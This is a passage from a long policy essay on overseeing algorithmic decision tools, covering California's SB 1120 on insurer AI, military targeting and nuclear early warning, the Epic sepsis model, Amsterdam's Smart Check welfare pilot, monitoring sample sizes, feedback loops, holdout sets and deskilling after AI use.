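A limit on authority can apply to only one kind of decision. Under California's SB 1120, a health insurer's staff may approve a doctor's request for treatment, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or change it on grounds of medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). The governor signed the law on 28 September 2024, and it took effect the following January. It covers both health plans and disability insurers, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

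Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* quotes a clause in the law under which AI may not "deny, delay or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. The clause doesn't mention approval, so an insurer can apparently let a tool approve routine requests. This reading is uncertain because another clause reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional, and an approval could count as one.

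Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense because mistakes in each do different harm. Wrongly approving a scan usually loses the insurer some money, while wrongly refusing one may leave a patient without a diagnosis. Wrong approvals can also injure patients, as when surgery is unnecessary, but in that case the patient's own doctor has asked for the operation.

A tool that cannot refuse requests can still influence refusals. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet its medical criteria. The tool approves 800, ten of them wrongly, and the other 200 go to physicians. Of those 200, 110 meet the criteria. Physicians who know how the queue works know that the tool approved none of the requests in it, and they may treat that as advice to refuse. If they wrongly refuse 10% of the 110 qualifying requests, 11 patients lose care. The insurer could weaken the signal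 by mixing some of the 800 approved requests, unmarked, into the physicians' queue.

SB 1120 also does not guarantee that the licensed reviewer will take enough time over each request. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months after an automated system had marked the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If doctors reviewed requests that quickly under SB 1120, a licensed person would still formally have made every refusal. The law does help a little by barring an insurer's AI from basing its determinations solely on group data, so the AI has to take account of the patient's own records or circumstances.

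### Military targets and nuclear weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that supplies a targeting tool only to an army has no duties under it. If the company also sells the same tool to the police, it has to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

Rules written for weapons mostly don't cover such tools either. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies to weapon systems with autonomous functions. Diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have worked with a definition that covers weapons able to select and attack a target without human intervention. A program that gives an officer a ranked list of suspected fighters doesn't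 fire a weapon, and the officer intervenes by choosing from the list. The officer must still follow the laws of war, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but those laws don't specify how to check a model's output.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system described by *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. If those figures are right, up to about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants, called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle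 the dispute because nobody has published the records. On the officers' account, a human approved every strike, so a treaty that banned only weapons operating without human intervention would not have covered these strikes.

Governments have not closed this gap. Members of the UN group on autonomous weapons, which is due to report to a review conference in November 2026, have not agreed on a binding treaty. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, some countries endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

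The main powers have said more about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. An American policy review had gone further in 2022, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. Russia joined neither joint statement, and inspectors cannot verify any of these commitments.

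The word "informing" is important because a president may keep complete control over the launch order and still base the decision on a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the report. He had the outside information that a good reviewer needs. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one probability of attack might have deprived him of that information.

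The FDA does not accept that doctors have time to review the basis of advice in an emergency, and a leader facing a reported missile attack may have only minutes. A commitment to leave the final decision to people is therefore useful but covers too little. A stronger commitment would also keep AI from combining the sources of a warning, so that commanders could compare the separate sources. This restriction would have a drawback if AI detected real attacks sooner or filtered out false alarms better than people do, but outsiders have very little evidence on either point.

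### Introducing a tool in stages

For ordinary tools, a deployer can find out much more before it commits itself. A cautious introduction has six stages:

1. Test the tool on the deployer's own past cases.
2. Run it silently beside current practice, without showing staff its output.
3. Pilot it with a small number of real cases and written rules for stopping.
4. Expand to more sites or people if the pilot succeeds.
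5. Monitor a sample of cases for as long as the tool is in use.
6. Withdraw it if it falls below the required standard.

The second and third stages can each reveal faults that the previous one could not. Testing on past cases shows whether the tool works for local people, but the records may be more complete than the data available when a decision is made. Silent running uses live data, but staff don't see the tool's advice, so only a pilot shows how they use it, including whether they follow bad advice.

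Stopping rules work best if the deployer writes them before anyone has an interest in the result. Suppose an agency checks the first 100 cases in a pilot and will stop if more than five contain a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is 10%, the agency will stop the pilot about 94% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, it will stop needlessly less than 2% of the time. A pilot this small can identify a bad tool, but it can't reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 7% one.

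### The Epic sepsis alert

In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan tested the model on its own patients (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

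Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. According to Patient Safety Solutions, at the threshold the hospital used, the model gave alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Staff received alerts for about 6,900 stays, of which about 840 (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed about 1,700 other sepsis cases.

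Epic had calculated correctly, but it had defined sepsis by billing codes, one of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one. A hospital that looked only at the supplier's AUC would not have learned about the billing codes or the antibiotic orders.

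In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues evaluated this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
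| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revision addressed faults that critics had found in the first version, and it performed better at every site, which counts in favour of outside testing. But hospitals still can't copy each other's thresholds. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would miss many more patients.

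The figures also overstate how useful the tool is to a nurse who needs to act at once, because an alert counts as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. When the researchers counted only sepsis that followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.

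Ideally, the hospitals would have run both versions silently, because alerts can change how doctors treat and test patients, and those choices help determine who counts as having sepsis. But the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they switched the live alerts to the new version and ran the old one in the background. A hospital can easily run a tool silently before adopting it, but doing so afterwards may be very hard.

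*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models for sepsis, readmission and other outcomes performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own. A hospital therefore needs its own figures on how well a model performs, even when the supplier reports its results honestly.

### Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare claims

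Amsterdam prepared far more thoroughly than most organisations that deploy such tools. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a tool to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

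The developers used an interpretable model with 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on real applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

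That comparison uses the city's preferred fairness measure, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The city chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By another measure, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. The two measures give opposite results because the model flagged 53% of the non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of the Dutch ones.

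The developers then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In internal tests the model also seemed to choose cases better than caseworkers did. Before the pilot, the city made the same claim in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, and added that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did.

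The model lost both advantages in the 2023 pilot. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that deserved attention. Its bias had reversed, so it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. In November the city's head of social affairs stopped the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Some staff had wanted another 12 months to improve it.

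Part of the failure came from a threshold that was too low. It suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, but in ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance might account for some of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both alike, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six. The city had made the whole project depend on this question, but the pilot was too small to settle it.

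The accounts also disagree about what the city compared. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker screening from the same months to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could not tell whether the applicants had changed or the model had failed. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each method would have shown which, though each half would have had only 800 cases.

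Still, the staged approach largely worked. The city found the first bias before it harmed anyone, found the second within months, and then stopped using the tool. Very few organisations that deploy such tools have published enough for outsiders to check whether they found bias and how they responded.

### How many cases monitoring needs

A tool that passes its pilot can get worse later. To notice, a deployer has to compare error rates in two periods, and ordinary variation makes small changes hard to see. The number of checked cases it needs in each period is approximately:

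n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the deployer 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 7%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The deployer therefore needs about 2,200 checked cases from before and 2,200 from after. A large agency that independently checks 40 random cases a day collects 2,200 in 11 weeks. A small clinic with 50 cases a week would need to check every case for 44 weeks to collect each set. By the end of the second set, the tool might have been making the extra errors for most of a year.

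| Change in the error rate | Checked cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,100 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% to 20% | 70 |

Monitoring can therefore catch a collapse in performance quickly but will often miss a slow decline. It is even less likely to detect a decline within a minority group. If one applicant in ten belongs to a particular group, the deployer has to check about 22,000 random cases per period to find the same two-point rise within that group. Checking a larger share of the group's cases would require far fewer checks overall.

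Small deployers could pool their results. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025. Together, they could detect within days a general decline in the model's performance, but the average would hide a fault at a single hospital. Frequent comparisons also increase the risk of false alarms. A deployer that runs 12 independent comparisons a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year. It can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each comparison, but it must then check more cases.

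Simple checks can find some faults without statistics of this kind. A daily count of missing family histories would have revealed the zeros in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. A developer can also work out a few scores by hand and compare them with the software's.

### Taking a tool out of use

Such a check might have helped the Dutch probation service. According to the state secretary's answer to parliament, the service adopted OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, in 2018 (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). In February 2026 the justice inspectorate announced that somebody had swapped formulas in one of the service's algorithms, which had therefore never predicted risk accurately. The inspectorate's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) puts the share of wrong risk assessments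 at about a quarter. The service used OxRec around 44,000 times a year, so roughly 11,000 assessments a year may have been wrong.

DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the probation service has now stopped using the tool. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 about a different fault, the use of postcodes, but the tool stayed in use for more than five years afterwards. Probation officers saw one offender's score at a time, so they had little chance of noticing the swapped formulas.

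Organisations don't always withdraw a tool when a better version comes out, either. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations still used Epic's original sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study and almost three after the second version came out. Some may have tested it locally and found that it worked well enough, while others may have lacked the money or staff to switch.

Before launch, a deployer can decide who has the power to switch the tool off, which results would require switching it off, and how staff would handle the next day's cases without it. Amsterdam could stop using its tool quickly because its caseworkers still knew how to screen applications. A hospital that has arranged its nurses' shifts around an alert needs a substitute ready, even if it is only a simple checklist. Without one, switching off a bad tool may look more dangerous than keeping it.

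### What limits cost

Delaying a good alert to test it can also lead to deaths. Research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality. Suppose a good alert would bring treatment forward by an hour for 500 patients a year, of whom 50 now die. If the link is causal, the alert would save about two lives a year, and delaying it for a three-month silent test would lead to an expected half a death. The test is probably still justified, because a hospital can't know beforehand that the alert is good, and the first version missed two thirds of the cases at Michigan. A three-year silent test would be harder to justify.

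A ban or withdrawal also sends decisions back to people. Amsterdam's own analysis found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city returned to the caseworkers' process when it dropped Smart Check, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Going back was also a decision, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center. That doesn't mean the city should have kept the model, which was no better than the caseworkers and would also have needed monitoring. The city could test its caseworkers the same way it tested the model.

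Using a tool for a different purpose can sometimes keep the benefit and reduce the harm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who criticised Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A mistake by such a tool might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. The tool would still use sensitive data, and some people would dislike the attention.

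Once a tool is available, people also tend to use it beyond its intended limits. The company behind COMPAS did not design it for sentencing, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and sentencing reports that include scores must carry written warnings. The restriction on judges seems hard to enforce, because a judge can't easily ignore a number she has just read, and nobody else can tell whether she did. If the court had instead kept the scores out of sentencing reports, anyone reading a report could have spotted a breach.

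An expiry date can catch this kind of drift, because the deployer has to ask again what staff are using the tool for. It also shifts the burden of proof from critics, who would otherwise have to prove that the tool is bad enough to remove, often without access to its data, to the deployer, who has to show that it is good enough to keep. If the benefits agency in the earlier example had lost its permission after the first year because it lacked good results, the tool would have caused 70 wrongful refusals instead of 210.

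## How using a tool changes data and skills

A deployer that must show every year that its tool is good enough to keep needs outcome data that the tool did not shape and staff who can judge a case without it. Using the tool can erode both. The data change through a feedback loop, in which a prediction changes a decision, the decision changes the recorded outcome, and that outcome becomes part of the data used to train or evaluate the next model.

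### Two districts with the same crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that uses its own records of past incidents to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B because police used to patrol A more. The force splits its next 1,000 patrols in the same proportion, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. On average, the 600 patrols in A find 60 crimes and the 400 in B find 40. The records now show 120 and 80, which is still a 60:40 split, so the new data seem to confirm the old.

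Chance will push any single city away from that average. If the patrols in A happen to find a few extra crimes early on, A gets more patrols, which find more crimes. In the model, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose mean is A's starting share. Starting with 60 and 40 incidents, A's share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. Starting with only 6 and 4, it could easily settle at 45% or 75%. The force won't learn from these records that the districts are alike, however long it collects them.

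The split grows if the force sends every patrol to the district with the higher count:

| | Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1,000 patrols | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 2,000 patrols | 260 | 40 | 87% |
| After 3,000 patrols | 360 | 40 | 90% |

Dividing patrols between two districts in proportion to recorded crime doesn't prevent the model from eventually sending every patrol to the district with slightly more crime. This happens even when patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other.

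Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the force gives reports and patrol findings equal weight, the paper's formula gives the 11% district about 53.6% of the patrols, close to its 52.4% share of the crime. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't. Records can also be very inaccurate from the start. In the Oakland data they used, one area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated daily drug use was only 56% higher in the first.

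The paper's remedy is to discard a larger share of the incidents from places that police visit more. With a 60:40 split, the force keeps 40% of the 60 new incidents that patrols find in A and 60% of the 40 they find in B. That leaves 24 in each district, which correctly suggests equal crime. This discards 52 of the 100 new records, though the force could keep them all by giving each incident in A less weight. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing tool, forecasts based on the corrected records stayed near the estimated crime rates but were still noisy. No correction works for a district that gets no patrols, so the force would have to send a few there at random.

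The model is much simpler than a real police force, which knows more about a district than its number of incidents. It shows that a feedback loop can arise without prejudice or faulty arithmetic, but it can't measure how strong the loop is in a particular city.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcomes

If a hospital withholds treatment because of a prediction, the outcome it sees may only show the effect of withholding it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live for six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond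 better to radiotherapy.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Fast-growing tumour: alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour: alive after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| After, when only slow-growing tumours get it | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

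Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can reinforce its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, nobody will find out, because none of them receives it.

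Checking calibration would give some warning in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment, because either doctors treat the same patients as before or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed. A hospital that requires models to stay calibrated after deployment would therefore exclude any tool that changes outcomes.

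A useful tool can look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients with sepsis a 60% chance of developing dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, and only 30 patients develop it. The model seems to have predicted twice the true risk, although 60 patients might have developed the condition without the warning. A stopping rule based on accuracy could lead the hospital to withdraw a tool that was helping patients. If the hospital instead retrains the model on these results, the new version may underestimate the risk to similar patients, and doctors may not treat them in time.

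### Keeping some cases out of the loop

The deployer can find out what effect a tool has by comparing people whose decisions it influenced with similar people whose decisions it didn't. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers give the tool to randomly chosen wards or teams and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other wards or teams. The Penda trials made a similar comparison between individual clinicians. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

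A deployer that keeps retraining its tool also needs a regular supply of cases that the tool has not influenced. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients and training the next version only on that group. The group has to be random, so patients who got a score but no treatment can't be used instead, because doctors probably had reasons to think they were safe.

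The researchers applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, they estimated that the best holdout would be about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A smaller group would make the next version less accurate for everyone, while a larger one would deprive more women of the score. The estimate is rough because the researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data instead.

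The women in the holdout lose any benefit of the score. If the score prevented one case of pre-eclampsia for every 500 women, withholding it from 10,300 would lead to about 21 extra cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding holdouts can be less ethical, since a score that gets worse harms everyone who relies on it. That is a good argument if the score would get worse without a holdout and no other method would do less harm, but a hospital would still have to explain the decision to the women who developed pre-eclampsia because of it.

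Small deployers would find it much harder to maintain a holdout. Under the paper's assumptions, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a hospital with 4,000 pregnancies instead of 400,000 would need about 1,030 women, or a quarter of its patients. It would do better to share a holdout with other hospitals.

Random checks have a similar cost in lending. Suppose a lender gives €5,000 loans to 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its tool would have refused. If 60 of them default and repay nothing, the lender loses €300,000 but learns that 70% of these refusals would have been mistakes. In other areas, such checks would be unacceptable. For example, no court would release dangerous defendants at random to improve a dataset. Researchers can sometimes learn from existing differences between decision-makers instead, as Angelova and colleagues did with strict and lenient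 judges.

Recording what staff did and why is cheaper and exposes nobody to extra risk. If the record shows that a patient received fluids because of an alert, developers can try to estimate what would have happened without the fluids. Balcarcel and colleagues describe models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models depend on the record containing everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If a doctor treated a patient for looking grey but left that out of the notes, the model may wrongly estimate that the treatment made the patient worse.

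Many hospitals may not have planned for how using a tool changes data and skills. The systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that models already in clinical use may lack a strategy for updating.

### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

Using a tool may also change people's skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this rate at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

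The study compares 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months or so before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have come to rely on the tool and searched less carefully when it was off. But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which is when they do most of the searching.

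The drop was about as large after adjusting for patients' age and sex. This is some evidence that a simple change in the patients doesn't explain it, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, which could happen without any loss of skill if their earlier rates were high partly by luck.

The results with the tool switched on make me-too explanations about the patients more plausible.

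Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 trials, which the paper cites, found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. The later rates with and without AI would both be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less careful whether or not they were using AI. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

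The rate with AI was below the original rate without it, so the paper doesn't show that AI still spots more cancers overall. One expert took the paper to show this, in comments the Science Media Centre collected for journalists. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination without AI. That is mildly reassuring, but there were so few that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

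The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" that endoscopists learn from working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for one period with AI and another without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, although it is only weak evidence that AI damages that skill.

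Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. A fall in effort or attention seems more likely, and might be quicker to reverse.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A beginner who uses AI from the first day may never learn what those endoscopists knew. Several recent experiments have tested what people can do alone after AI has helped them.

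Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no student had AI. A third group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well in the exam.

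Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, in which participants did worse on their own and gave up more often after about ten minutes of AI help. Ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, so they may have become less willing to persist with difficult problems.

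Using AI can also improve people's own skills. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better letters alone than people who had practised without it, perhaps because the AI gave them good examples. Feedback seems to help mainly when the AI also explains its output. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, when people got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain.

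None of these experiments followed professionals through years of work with a decision-support tool. But they suggest that help is most likely to harm learning when it supplies the answer, as most decision-support tools do.

Whether staff lose a skill or never acquire it affects when a deployer will notice the problem. Suppose a benefits agency replaces 5% of its reviewers each year, regardless of length of service. After ten years, about 40% of its reviewers will have learned the job with the tool. The agency could test its experienced staff after a year, find no loss of skill, and still end up with many reviewers who can't assess a claim without the tool.

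### Practising without the tool

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off. They divide the change in unaided performance by the time between two tests. For example, a reviewer whose unaided accuracy falls from 85% to 79% in two years is losing three percentage points a year. The researchers tried their framework only in a computer simulation, so it is not yet known how well such tests work with real staff.

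Routine work produces too little data to show whether an individual doctor's skill has declined. By the sample-size formula for monitoring, a hospital would need about 820 examinations per doctor before the tool arrived and 820 after to reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each before it arrived. A hospital could instead test doctors on recorded examinations in which experts had already identified every growth, but doctors would probably take more care in a test than on a busy afternoon.

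Regular work without the tool may not be enough to preserve skills. In the Polish study, 47% of the examinations after the tool arrived took place without it, so if AI caused the drop, doing nearly half of the work unaided didn't prevent it. If something else was the cause, the study provides no evidence either way on whether unaided work helps.

Doctors also miss more when they work without a good tool. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, and a doctor does 100 of her 1,000 examinations a year without it. About eight patients a year will leave with an adenoma that the tool would have helped her find. A hospital could reduce this number by having her search first and then switch on the AI for a second look, but a second look takes time.

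Beginners probably need a different arrangement. A trainee could learn to assess cases alone, getting feedback on each before she sees the tool's advice. The Turkish results suggest that training could use hints instead of answers, although the students who got hints did no better in the exam than those who had no AI. A training programme would therefore have to show that its graduates can work alone, whatever help they had during training.

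### The same rejection everywhere

A shared tool can undermine a job applicant's second chance, just as it can undermine a patient's second opinion. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 20% of them.

| | Qualified people whom all five reject |
|---|---|
| Five tools with independent errors | 3 |
| One shared tool | 2,000 |
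| One shared tool, with reviewers who each correct 30% of wrong rejections independently | 336 |

The tools in the first two rows are equally accurate, so no employer could see the difference in its own figures. With independent tools, the average person gets one wrong rejection and has four chances elsewhere. With a shared tool, 8,000 people get no wrong rejections and 2,000 get five each.

Reviewers can help a lot here because they give each applicant several chances of a different decision. But if they corrected only 2% of wrong rejections, about 1,800 people would still be rejected everywhere. The benefit would also be smaller than the table shows if the reviewers all read the same CV and shared the same prejudices.

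Buying AI tools from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Developers often train their models on similar data, and may build them on the same underlying model.

A shared tool may be more accurate than the alternatives, which gives each employer a strong reason to adopt it. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can be worse off overall when they all adopt it, even if each gains by switching. Regulators would need to compare decisions across employers to find the people whom every employer rejects, which would require collecting sensitive data about people who never got a job.

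The rejections can then affect the data used to train the next model. If every lender refuses someone, she cannot build a repayment record, so a later tool may rate her a poor risk because of those refusals.

### Auditing a tool with weaker reviewers

Using a tool can erode the data and skills that oversight depends on, which can make a faulty tool appear to improve. Suppose a deployer has reviewers re-examine 800 of a tool's decisions each year, 40 of which are wrong. In the first year the reviewers notice 36 of the errors, so the deployer estimates an error rate of 4.5%. Five years later, the reviewers have less practice and notice only 20. The estimate falls to 2.5%, although the true rate is still 5%. A manager could reasonably, but wrongly, take this as grounds for having fewer reviewers.

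Planted cases with known answers would reveal the decline, because the reviewers would catch fewer of those too. The deployer needs people who can establish the right answers without the tool, and it should choose them before all its staff have learned the job from the tool's advice. It could pay a small group of assessors to keep deciding ordinary cases unaided, and use a random sample of those cases as its holdout. This work would maintain their skills and supply data that the tool had not influenced. Ten such assessors might cost an agency several hundred thousand euros a year.

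## Whether human oversight protects faulty tools from challenge

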